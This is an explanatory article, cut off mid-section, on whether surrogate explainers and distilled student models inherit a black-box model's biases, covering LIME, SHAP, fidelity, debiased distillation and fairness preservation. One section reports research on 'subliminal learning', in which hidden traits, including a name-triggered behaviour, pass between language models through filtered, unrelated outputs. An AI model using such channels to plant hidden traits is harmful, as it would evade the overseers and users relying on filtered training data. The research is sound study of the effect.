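# Do explanation methods that mimic a black-box model reproduce its biases?

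## What a surrogate explainer is, and what it means to reproduce a bias

A surrogate explainer is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, so that people can study the simple model to learn how the complicated one behaves. Surrogate explainers are used in explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make machine-learning outputs understandable to the people who use or are affected by them.

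A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs using a rule that a computer derived from examples, not one that a programmer wrote. A bank might fit a model to the records of past borrowers and use it to score new applicants. Each record lists a borrower's income, debts and postcode (the features) and whether the borrower repaid (the label). If the model is a large neural network, nobody can follow the arithmetic behind a score. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if a company keeps it secret.

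*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons for wanting to know how a black-box model makes its decisions. Records of human decisions may contain prejudices, and a model fitted to them may reproduce those prejudices unnoticed. A model may also rely on accidental patterns in its training data. Outsiders can rarely inspect the model itself, but they can sometimes obtain its inputs and outputs. An analyst who has a few thousand applications to a bank, and the decision the bank's model made on each, can train a second, readable model to predict those decisions. The readable model is the surrogate, and the bank's model is the original.

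### Kinds of surrogate

A global surrogate is a readable model that imitates the original on every case. It is often a decision tree, a chart of tests such as "is the debt above this threshold?" in which every path ends in a decision. Another common choice is an additive model, which has a separate curve for each feature and adds up their values: score = h₀ + h₁(income) + h₂(debt) and so on. An analyst can plot each curve and see how the score changes as, for example, debt rises. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of this kind, with extra terms for pairs of features, to audit risk scores, including those of a lending company.

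A local surrogate imitates the original model only on one case and others close to it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME. It generates many altered versions of the case, such as a text with some words missing or a photograph with some patches greyed out. It runs each version through the original model, gives more weight to the versions closest to the starting case, and fits a linear model (a weighted sum of features) to the outputs. Formally, LIME picks the model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the original model, L measures the mismatch between g and f, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty that keeps g simple enough to read. The feature weights in g are the explanation. They hold only near the starting case, much as a straight line follows a curve for a short stretch, so an explanation of one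 applicant's rejection may not apply to the next applicant.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), divides the difference between one output and the average output among the features. It starts with the average over all cases, reveals the case's features one at a time, and records how much each changes the expected output. The order can change the result, so SHAP averages over all orders. Suppose a loan model uses only income and debt, and the average approval probability is 60 per cent. For one applicant, knowing only the income raises it to 75 per cent, knowing only the debt lowers it to 50, and knowing both gives 55. If income comes first, income gets +15 percentage points and debt gets −20. If debt comes first, debt gets −10 and income gets +5. The averages are +10 for income and −15 for debt, and 60 + 10 − 15 = 55.

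Lundberg and Lee treat any explanation of this sort as a model, and they show that LIME's linear model has the same additive form as SHAP. SHAP is a surrogate in a looser sense than a decision tree, because its output is a list of numbers about one applicant that can't be applied to another. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, build a predictor from such lists by averaging each feature's shares across many cases into a curve and then summing the curves.

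Distillation produces surrogates that are themselves neural networks. It trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, instead of or alongside the true labels. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to Buciluă and colleagues, who in 2006 fitted a small model to the predictions of a large collection of models to save computing power. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and its usual form, in which the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities, including those for wrong answers. For example, a teacher may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck that is still many times its probability of being a carrot. Such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises.

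Hinton and colleagues make small probabilities count in training by dividing the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 0 become roughly 95, 5 and 1 per cent at temperature 1, and 52, 29 and 19 per cent at temperature 5. The student trains on the flatter probabilities. Where true labels exist, Hinton and colleagues add a second training objective that rewards correct answers, usually with a much lower weight. The student may be no easier to read than its teacher, but it is relevant here because, like a readable surrogate, it learns from another model's outputs.

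### Fidelity

Fidelity measures how well a surrogate imitates the original model. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the average, over a set of cases, of a score comparing the two models' outputs. In the simplest version, it is the percentage of cases on which the two models agree.

The fidelity calculation doesn't use the true label. Suppose the bank's model rejects an applicant who would have repaid in full. A surrogate that also rejects her gains fidelity, and one that correctly approves her loses it. Because a surrogate can closely match an inaccurate model, Guidotti and colleagues distinguish fidelity from accuracy, which compares a model's outputs with what really happened.

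A local surrogate has to match the black-box model only near the case it explains. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws 50,000 synthetic cases within a set distance of that case and computes the typical difference (the root mean square) between the two models' predicted probabilities. A lower figure means a more faithful surrogate.

Rudin argues that no readable surrogate of a true black box can reach perfect fidelity, since a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the original on 90 per cent of cases misdescribes it on the other 10, and a user looking at one explanation cannot tell whether the surrogate is wrong in that case. Rudin also points out that a surrogate could match almost every output while using completely different features, so agreement on outputs does not guarantee agreement on reasons. Some writers define fidelity to include the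 reasons. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), for instance, defines it as agreement with the mechanisms behind the model's prediction, a much stronger property that a high rate of matching outputs does not establish. Unless qualified, fidelity means agreement of outputs.

### Group disparities and shortcuts

"Bias" has many meanings in machine learning. One is group disparity, a difference in a model's outputs between groups of people. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank, 500 from each of two groups, and the model approves 300 from one group and 200 from the other. The approval rates are 60 and 40 per cent, and the difference of 20 percentage points is the demographic parity gap, a standard measure of group disparity. Computing it requires only the decisions and the group memberships, so an analyst can compute it the same way for an original model and its surrogate. Unlike some other fairness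 measures, it does not account for who would have repaid.

A gap can arise even if the model never receives anyone's group as an input. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the example of a ZIP code acting as a proxy for race. Guidotti and colleagues describe a computer program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. Its inputs did not include ethnicity, but it marked down women and ethnic minorities based on surnames and places of birth.

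A shortcut is a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, which is a link that exists in the data but does not hold in general. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains the idea with a model that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Most waterbirds in the photographs have water behind them, but a landbird in front of a lake is still a landbird, so a model that relies on the background is using a shortcut. Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. If the model were supposed to classify habitats, it would be right to use the water.

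The two kinds of bias can overlap, as when a loan model uses postcodes as a shortcut and one group gets fewer loans as a result. A simple count of decisions reveals a disparity, but a shortcut can go undetected as long as the test cases resemble the training data, because a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background give the same answer for nearly every ordinary photograph. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard tests and fail when conditions change. A surrogate could therefore score high fidelity on ordinary photographs without sharing the original's shortcut.

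### Interventions and counterfactuals

Whether a model relies on the background or on a postcode is a question about cause and effect. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts such questions into seeing, doing and imagining. An analyst who notices that applicants from one postcode get fewer loans has only seen an association. The model may use the postcode, or people who live there may have larger debts.

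An intervention means changing something to find out what happens. The analyst could set every application to the same postcode, run the model again and compare the approval rate with the rate under a different postcode. A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as a rejected applicant as she would have been had she lived elsewhere. Anything that depends on her address changes with it, while everything else stays fixed. Editing the postcode field alone may not be enough, because if her rent would have been lower, that has to change too.

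Pearl observes that researchers cannot re-run an experiment on patients who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. An analyst with access to a model, however, can run it on a second version of the same case. Constructing the right second version is difficult, especially for texts and images, where the property to change is not stored in a table column. For such data, researchers refer to concepts, which are properties that a person can name and that may influence the output, such as gender or work experience in a CV. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) defines the causal concept effect as the average output when the concept has one value minus the average output when it has another. For an individual CV, the effect is the output for its counterfactual version minus the output for the original.

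Nobody can observe the CV that an applicant would have written as a person of another gender, so researchers use an approximate counterfactual, which is a real, edited or generated text that stands in for it. Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by using artificial data. A language model writes each text from a known list of concepts and fixed background material, so they can change one concept, hold the random elements constant and generate the text again. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) describes neural networks that learn to copy a black-box model's outputs and also how it responds to such changes.

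### Having a bias, showing it and removing it

Discussions of surrogates and bias often conflate three questions: whether the surrogate has the black-box model's bias, whether the explanation shows it, and whether anything removes it.

The bank approves 300 of 500 applicants from one group and 200 of 500 from the other, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate with perfect fidelity has the same gap because it makes the same decisions. A surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity differs from the bank on 50 of the 1,000 applicants, and the size of its gap depends on which 50. If it approves 50 people from the disadvantaged group whom the bank rejected, that group's approval rate rises to 50 per cent and the gap halves to 10 points. If it instead rejects 50 people from that group whom the bank approved, the rate falls to 30 per cent and the gap grows to 30 points, although fidelity is still 95 per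 cent.

An auditor wants the surrogate to reproduce the full gap, because a smaller gap would make the bank look fairer than it is. Tan and colleagues' audit relies on this. They train one additive model on the lender's risk scores and another on whether borrowers defaulted, then compare the two models' curves. If living in a certain area raises the predicted risk much more in the first model than in the second, the auditor has a reason to look at how the lender treats that area. The comparison depends on the quality of the outcome data, which may also reflect past discrimination.

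The same surrogate does harm if the bank replaces the black box with it. Balagopalan and colleagues note that people use global surrogates in place of the black box as well as to explain it, and a bank might well prefer a decision tree that its staff can read. A faithful tree would turn down the same 300 people in the disadvantaged group.

A surrogate can have a bias without making it visible to a reader. The tree may reject applicants by postcode, and a reader who does not know which groups live where will see only a test on addresses. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that no method with access only to inputs and outputs can certify that a model applies the same criteria to every group. They reason that someone could build a model that discriminates among real applicants but gives fair outputs on the artificial cases an explanation method sends it.

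Removing a bias is a further step, and researchers have developed mitigation methods that alter the training data, the model or the way it runs. An explanation may help them decide where to start, but it doesn't change the original model. An analyst could delete the postcode test from the surrogate tree, but the bank's model would keep rejecting the same applicants until someone changed it or replaced it with the edited tree.

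## How training on a model's outputs passes on its biases

A surrogate learns about the original model only from its outputs, so any bias it copies must come through them. Researchers have studied this mostly in distillation, because they can build a teacher model with a known bias, train a student model on its outputs and test the student for the same bias.

### The distillation loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. In distillation it usually has two parts:

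loss = γ · L_label + α · L_teacher

L_label is large when the student gives the true label a low probability. L_teacher is large when the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. The experimenter chooses the weights γ and α. The teacher part is

L_teacher = −τ² Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ

where τ is the temperature, the sum runs over the possible classes, and pⱼ and qⱼ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for class j at that temperature. Raising the temperature weakens the corrections that the teacher part makes to the student, by a factor of about τ². Hinton and colleagues multiply by τ² to cancel this, so that the balance between the two parts stays roughly the same at any temperature.

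Suppose τ = 1 and the teacher gives a loan applicant an 80 per cent chance of approval. The teacher part is 0.59 if the student outputs 60 per cent, 0.50 if it outputs 80 and 0.64 if it outputs 95, so the student does best by matching the teacher's figure. Training on the label "approved" would instead push the student towards 100 per cent. Hinton and colleagues also show that, at high temperatures, minimising the teacher part amounts to minimising the squared difference between the two models' raw scores, if each model's scores are centred on zero.

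This precision matters because a probability shows how far a case is from the teacher's decision boundary, the line or surface on which the model is evenly split between two answers, while a label shows only which side the case falls on. Approvals at 51 per cent and 99 per cent have the same label, but the first is much closer to the boundary. In a two-class model with a linear score z, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−z), so anyone who has the probability can calculate the score, which is proportional to the distance from the boundary.

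*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a drawing. Each training case has a circle around it whose radius is the distance to the teacher's boundary. Many lines separate the two classes correctly, and each may rely on different features, but a student that matches the teacher's probabilities needs a line that touches every circle.

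The teacher's probabilities can carry information about cases missing from the student's training data. Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from the data they used to train a student. The student's baseline score for 3, a single constant, was much too low, but after they raised it, the student classified 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set correctly. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

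### How a linear student recovers the teacher's weights

Ojha and colleagues work out the case where teacher and student are both linear. Each computes a score w·x + b from m features x, where w is a list of m weights and b is a constant. To match the labels, written as y = +1 or −1, a model only needs (w·x + b)y to be greater than zero for every training case. Many different sets of weights usually meet this condition.

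A student that trains on the teacher's scores has to satisfy w·x + b = z for every case, where z is the teacher's score. Each case supplies one equation, and there are m + 1 unknowns: the m weights and b. If m + 1 of the cases are independent, meaning that no equation follows from the others, the equations have exactly one solution. The teacher's own weights satisfy all of them, because those weights produced the scores. The solution is therefore the teacher. (To check independence, one has to append a constant 1 to each case to stand for b, since m + 1 lists of only m numbers can never be independent.)

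Suppose a lender's model uses two features. The first, x₁, is 1 if the applicant has a certain qualification and 0 otherwise. The second, x₂, is 1 if the applicant lives in a favoured postcode. The model computes z = x₁ + 2x₂ and approves anyone with a score above zero. With two features, three cases are enough:

| Applicant (x₁, x₂) | Teacher's score | Equation for the student |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | w₁ + b = 1 |
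| (0, 1) | 2 | w₂ + b = 2 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | w₁ + w₂ + b = 3 |

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives w₂ = 2. Subtracting the second from the third gives w₁ = 1, and then b = 0. The student gives the postcode twice the weight of the qualification, as the teacher does. If the teacher outputs probabilities of 73, 88 and 95 per cent instead of scores, converting them to scores leads to the same answer.

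If the student had been trained only on the teacher's labels, it could have matched them with different weights. The teacher approves all three applicants, and a student with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and b = 1 also approves them while ignoring the postcode.

The algebra is the same for weights that a lender could defend and weights that it could not. The result requires a student that can represent the teacher, which a small tree or a linear surrogate of a complicated model cannot do. It also requires features that vary separately. If everyone with the qualification lived in the favoured postcode and nobody else did, the scores would determine only the sum of the weights on qualification and postcode.

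Neural networks have no such guarantee, so Ojha and colleagues measured how closely students' decision boundaries match their teachers'. They trained a teacher on three versions of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits: the original grey images, digits on coloured backgrounds, and digits pasted onto photographs. They trained the students only on the grey images. To compare two networks, they took the plane through three random images and calculated how much the networks' predictions overlapped on it, where 1 is a perfect match. Distillation raised the overlap with the teacher from 0.91 to 0.93 on grey digits, from 0.42 to 0.67 on coloured ones and from 0.47 to 0.59 on photographs. The overlap rose most on the kinds of images the students had never seen, though their boundaries there still differed substantially from the teacher's.

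### Biases that students pick up

The most direct test of inherited bias in this work uses FairFace, a collection of face photographs labeled by gender and by seven racial groups. Ojha and colleagues assembled two training sets with different racial mixes. A gender classifier trained on the balanced set was about equally accurate for every group, while one trained on the skewed set did relatively badly on one group. They trained the teacher on the skewed set and the students, which had the same architecture, only on the balanced set.

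A student trained only on the balanced set was roughly fair. A second student, also trained to imitate the teacher on the same photographs, was more accurate overall, but the gain was smaller for the group the teacher handled badly. Both students were trained on the same images, so the new disparity must have come from the teacher's probabilities. The disparity is in accuracy, not demographic parity, and a developer who checks only average accuracy could easily miss it.

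Another experiment by Ojha and colleagues gives a clearer idea of how much passes. They trained a teacher on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while randomly altering the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They then tested how often a network gives the same answer for a photograph and a recoloured version of it:

| Network | Same answer after recolouring |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 92.5% |
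| Student trained alone | 71.3% |
| Student that imitated the teacher's probabilities | 82.1% |

Neither student saw recoloured photographs in training, but imitating the teacher closed about half the gap between the students and the teacher. When the researchers repeated the distillation with a teacher that had no colour training, the students' agreement dropped considerably, so the effect depends on the colour-trained teacher rather than on distillation in general. The same process could pass on harmful properties as well as useful ones such as insensitivity to colour.

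Measuring fidelity on ordinary test cases can miss much of what a student model has learned from its teacher. Ojha and colleagues found that on ImageNet photographs, a distilled student agreed with its teacher only slightly more often than a student trained independently, which already agreed on at least 75 per cent of images. On images reduced to outlines, some forms of distillation raised agreement from 12 per cent to 30 per cent or more.

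### Debiased teachers with biased students

*Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer* (Lee and Lee, 2023) found that students often do not inherit the debiasing of their teachers. Lee and Lee trained the teachers with group DRO, which reduces bias by minimising the error on whichever group the model handles worst. Each group is a combination of label and shortcut feature, such as landbirds in front of water. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student, using data that still contained the spurious correlation. In the bird photographs, only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against a mismatched background.

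The experiments covered four shortcuts: the background in bird photographs, gender as a cue for blond hair, words that name demographic groups as a cue for toxic comments, and negation words such as "never" as a cue for the logical relation between two sentences. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst group.

| Shortcut | Debiased teacher | Student, labels only | Student, labels and teacher equally | Student, teacher only | Student, transplanted layer |
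|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 90.8 | 33.8 | 67.9 | 84.9 | 87.5 |
| Gender | 90.7 | 44.1 | 62.0 | 84.4 | 89.5 |
| Identity words | 78.9 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Negation words | 78.8 | 14.1 | 46.2 | 51.0 | 70.2 |

When training weighted the labels and the teacher's outputs equally, students fell short of their teachers by 10 points for identity words and by 23 to 33 points for the other shortcuts. They still did better than students trained on labels alone, so distillation passed on part of the teacher's improvement.

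Dropping the labels helped in every case, and for bird backgrounds it recovered most of what had been lost. The background predicts nearly all the labels, so the label term in the training loss encourages the student to rely on the background. Training only on the teacher's outputs reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, because the teacher's answers also match the background in most photographs.

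The result for negation words partly reflects the student's weaker overall performance, since its average accuracy was only 57.5 per cent, against 80.3 for the teacher. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is a better measure of how much a model relies on the shortcut. That gap was 1.5 points for the teacher and 11.3 for the student that learned equally from the labels and the teacher.

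Lee and Lee's remedy gives the student a frozen copy of the teacher's last layer, which turns internal features into a decision. They then train the rest of the student to reproduce the teacher's internal features, giving 50 times the weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. The extra weight matters a great deal for some shortcuts. Without it, worst-group accuracy on the bird data was 71.4 per cent, lower than with pure imitation.

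Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, attribute the problem to small students and to the order in which networks learn. Simple features, such as the colour of a background, appear in a network's early layers. The researchers trained a network on the bird photographs for one pass, then attached a simple classifier to each layer. The classifiers on the early layers confidently misclassified nearly every bird in the worst group. Tiwari and colleagues use these confident mistakes to decide which examples should count more in the teacher part of the loss, and report better worst-group accuracy than the transplant gives.

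In October 2025, *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) reported a larger comparison, which combined eight mitigation methods, plus ordinary training, with four families of language and image networks in five sizes. It measured the spurious gap, which is accuracy on ordinary test data minus accuracy on data where the shortcut fails. Students were generally less accurate than their teachers on both kinds of data. Averaged over the experiments, students and teachers differed by 5.1 points on ordinary data, 7.3 points where the shortcut fails and 12.7 points in the spurious gap. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the others, because the change in the gap can't exceed the sum of the changes in the two accuracies, which is 12.4 points. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size.

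Cheng and colleagues also compared distilled students with models of the same size that used the same mitigation method without a teacher. Distillation improved accuracy on ordinary data but made almost no difference on data where the shortcut fails, so the spurious gap widened. Lee and Lee found that a teacher helped, but most of that benefit is relative to a student with no mitigation at all, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

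The effect also depends on the kind of bias. In the text experiments by Cheng and colleagues, some tests were designed to make a particular shortcut fail, such as sentence pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Teachers typically outperformed their students by 0 to 5 points on these tests. On other tests, which used a different dataset for the same task, the difference in the spurious gap ranged from −5 to 0 points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a student's overall robustness can look stable while it becomes more prone to one bias and less prone to another.

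### Traits passed through unrelated outputs

In all these experiments, the teacher's outputs concerned the task in which the bias appeared. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through outputs unrelated to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Researchers instruct a language model to love owls and then have it write sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a second copy of the original model on what remains. The second copy then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal.

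The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats and a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters. The original model chose the cat in 3.1 per cent of responses. The figure was 2.9 per cent for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher and 91.1 per cent for a student trained on numbers from the teacher biased towards cats.

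The effect usually requires teacher and student to start from the same model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes several of the original researchers, notes that the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Li and colleagues tested this requirement on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They gave the network extra outputs that were not used in training the teacher, then trained the student to match only those outputs on random noise. A student with the teacher's starting weights then classified 75.2 per cent of real digits correctly, while one with different starting weights classified 9.5 per cent correctly, about the same as guessing.

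This happens because training on one output can change weights that also affect other outputs. Suppose teacher and student both start with the weights (0, 0), and training moves the teacher to (1, 2), the weights of the lender's model above. The student is then trained to match a different output, the sum of the two weights. This sum is 3 for the teacher and 0 for the student, so the first training step raises both of the student's weights equally, say to (0.3, 0.3). The weight on the postcode rises even though the student has learned nothing about postcodes, and the student's squared distance from the teacher drops from 5 to 3.38.

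*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) gives the general condition for a training step to bring the student's weights closer to the teacher's. If the step changes the student's weights by δ, and the teacher lies at a displacement d from their common starting point, the squared distance between them changes by ‖δ‖² − 2δ·d. A small enough step therefore brings the student closer whenever δ·d is positive, meaning the step points at least partly in the teacher's direction. Li and colleagues' approximation implies that matching any output of the teacher produces such a step, provided that the two networks' weights are close together. The argument does not apply to networks with different starting weights, because weights in the same position then have different functions.

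This reasoning covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tracked the digit experiment throughout training and found that the steps stayed weakly but consistently aligned with the direction that improves digit recognition.

More recent experiments have tested traits that look more like discrimination than a favourite animal does. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and for none with male names. Hatami and colleagues used models that take both images and text. They trained teachers to prefer pictures of certain animals, or faces with features such as a beard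 or a hat, then trained students on the numbers the teachers output for images of geometric shapes. These students picked the favoured animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than students of an unbiased teacher.

Dubiński and colleagues also found a trait that passed to the student through the teacher's probabilities but not through its chosen words. The teacher could predict the outputs of a small random network, and the student learned from unrelated text. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs when it was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word, but none when it saw only the words the teacher picked.

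Researchers mainly disagree about how robust the effect is in language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of training that takes less computation because it keeps a model's weights fixed and learns a small set of additions to them. In their experiments the effect peaked at intermediate sizes of LoRA and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as its training, but in only 19.9 per cent when the instruction mentioned ChatGPT instead of Qwen. The untrained model named it in 8.9 per cent. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) likewise describes the effect as unreliable across biases, models and training choices. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues'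 digit network learned by changing its ordinary weights. Still, a preference that appears in one experiment may well not appear in a slightly different one.

### What decides whether a bias passes

The transfer data are the cases on which the student imitates the teacher. Lee and Lee tested their influence by replacing the bird photographs with ImageNet, which has no particular link between waterbirds and water. With the transplanted layer and no extra weighting, worst-group accuracy on the birds rose from 71.4 to 82.1 per cent. On the hair-colour task, the same replacement lowered it from 89.0 to 80.6 per cent, perhaps because general photographs contain less information about facial details. Good transfer data must therefore break the spurious correlation and still involve the features that the task needs. Better data also worked best of the three remedies that Cheng and colleagues tried,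 reducing the difference between the teacher's and student's spurious gaps from 12.7 to 8.2 points.

The architectures of the teacher and student also affect how much is passed on. Ojha and colleagues found that properties pass poorly from transformers, which can relate any part of an image to any other, to convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring patches. In one test, they used images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. A convolutional teacher that relied on shape in 81 per cent of its correct decisions made its convolutional student rely more on shape. A transformer that relied on shape in about 62 per cent barely changed the same kind of student. Images designed to fool a convolutional teacher usually fooled its distilled students more often than independent ones, but images designed to fool a transformer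 did not.

A difference in size can have a similar effect. Cheng and colleagues found that students most closely matched teachers of about their own size, and that a larger teacher could widen the spurious gap. For their smallest students under ordinary training, the gap grew from 6.5 to 8.1 points when a larger teacher replaced a medium one. Distilling through a chain of gradually smaller models reduced the average difference between teacher and student from 12.7 to 9.9 points.

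Shared starting weights matter most when the outputs have no visible connection to the bias. According to Blank and colleagues, an instruction to love owls shifts a model's internal activity in a certain direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Other models represent the same idea by a different direction, so on this account they can't learn it from the numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a possible exception from Draganov and colleagues, in which traits passed between different models when the training prompts covered a broad range of subjects. For ordinary shortcuts, shared starting weights matter much less. When Cheng and colleagues started students from their teachers' weights, the difference in spurious gap shrank only from 12.7 to 11.5 points.

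A bias therefore passes to the student most easily when it affects the teacher's probabilities on the transfer data and the student can represent it, as in the FairFace experiment. A teacher's resistance to a shortcut passes less easily, because the shortcut fits most of the transfer data and a small student can score well by using it. Traits that don't visibly affect the outputs seldom pass unless the two models have a common origin. A decision tree that an auditor fits to a bank's decisions shares no weights with the bank's network, so it can pick up only biases that change decisions about applicants in the auditor's sample.

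## How much of a group disparity a simple surrogate preserves

A decision tree or a linear model is usually too simple to match a neural network on every case. How much of the network's group disparity it keeps depends on where it goes wrong. In *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* (2021), Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues say that an explanation preserves fairness when a fairness measure M has nearly the same value for the surrogate as for the original:

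|M(original) − M(surrogate)| ≤ ε

Here M could be the demographic parity gap, and ε is the largest difference in M between the original model and its surrogate that the analyst will accept. Dai and colleagues care about preserving fairness because many people who rely on explanations lack the data to measure the original model's disparity directly. A surrogate that fails the condition may hide the model's unfairness or suggest unfairness where there is none.

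### The signed-error theorem

Balagopalan and colleagues proved which errors matter. Let f(x) be the original's output for person x and g(x) the surrogate's. The signed error is e(x) = g(x) − f(x), so that g(x) = f(x) + e(x). If the outputs are decisions, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the error is +1 when the surrogate approves someone the original rejects, −1 in the opposite case and 0 when they agree. Averaging over groups A and B gives

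mean_A(g) − mean_B(g) = [mean_A(f) + mean_A(e)] − [mean_B(f) + mean_B(e)]

= [mean_A(f) − mean_B(f)] + [mean_A(e) − mean_B(e)]

The left-hand side is the surrogate's demographic parity gap, and the first bracket in the last line is the original model's. The surrogate's gap minus the original's therefore equals the difference between the two groups' mean signed errors. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds however well or badly the surrogate matches the original. It also holds for predicted probabilities, with average probabilities in place of approval rates.

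Suppose the original approves 70 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, a gap of 30 points. Three surrogates each disagree with it on 10 people per group, so all three have 90 per cent fidelity in both groups:

| Surrogate | Approved in A | Approved in B | Mean signed error in A | Mean signed error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks the gap | 62 | 48 | −8 points | +8 points | 14 |
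| Preserves the gap | 70 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Enlarges the gap | 78 | 32 | +8 points | −8 points | 46 |

In group A, the surrogate that shrinks the gap rejects nine people whom the original model approves and approves one whom the original rejects. In group B, it approves nine whom the original rejects and rejects one whom the original approves. The surrogate that enlarges the gap makes the opposite errors in each group, and the one that preserves the gap makes five errors in each direction in each group. All three make ten errors per group, so an analyst could not distinguish them even by computing fidelity separately for each group.

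Fidelity limits how far the surrogate's gap can differ from the original's. A group's mean signed error can't be larger than its rate of disagreement, so if the original's gap is 30 points and the surrogate disagrees with it on 10 per cent of cases in each group, the surrogate's gap must lie between 10 and 50 points. Guaranteeing a gap within 2 points of the original's requires 99 per cent fidelity in both groups.

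However, unequal fidelity does not always distort the gap. A surrogate that matches the original on everyone in group A and on 80 of the 100 people in group B still has the original's 30-point gap if its 20 errors there are split evenly between wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

### Why errors fall in one direction

A simple surrogate can err systematically, so its errors may not cancel as random errors often would. Dai and colleagues give an example in which the original model gives a positive answer when a feature exceeds 6 for one group and 5 for the other. A developer might have introduced the difference to make the model fairer. If the groups are the same size, a surrogate with a single threshold does best at about 5.5, which is wrong for both. If one group is a minority, the surrogate's threshold moves towards the majority's. Dai and colleagues found this shift in LIME when the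 minority made up 27 per cent of the population.

Replacing two group thresholds with one can remove a disparity or create one, as an invented example shows. Suppose the feature is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in both groups, and the original model's threshold is 6 for one group and 5 for the other. It approves 40 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second. A surrogate with a threshold of 5.5 approves 45 per cent of each, so the 10-point gap disappears, although fidelity is 95 per cent in both groups. Now suppose the second group's values run from −1 to 9 instead. The original approves 40 per cent of each group, but the surrogate approves 45 per cent of the first and 35 per cent of the second, which creates a 10-point gap.

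In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues used artificial data to look for causes of unequal fidelity between groups. In separate experiments, they varied how differently a feature related to the outcome in the two groups, removed part of the disadvantaged group's range from the training data, and withheld a feature that affects the outcome. All three changes increased the disparities in LIME's explanations, and the increases were larger when the model being explained was a neural network than when it was a linear model. Differing relationships and missing features had similar effects in real census data on income.

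### How large the errors are in practice

Balagopalan and colleagues audited surrogates on four datasets. The outcomes were whether an adult earns more than $50,000, a law student passes the bar exam, a patient dies in intensive care, and a defendant reoffends. For each dataset, they trained two originals, a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) and a neural network with one hidden layer. They explained each original with LIME, SHAP, an additive model and a small decision tree. No model received the group attribute, which was sex for the income and intensive-care data and race for the other two.

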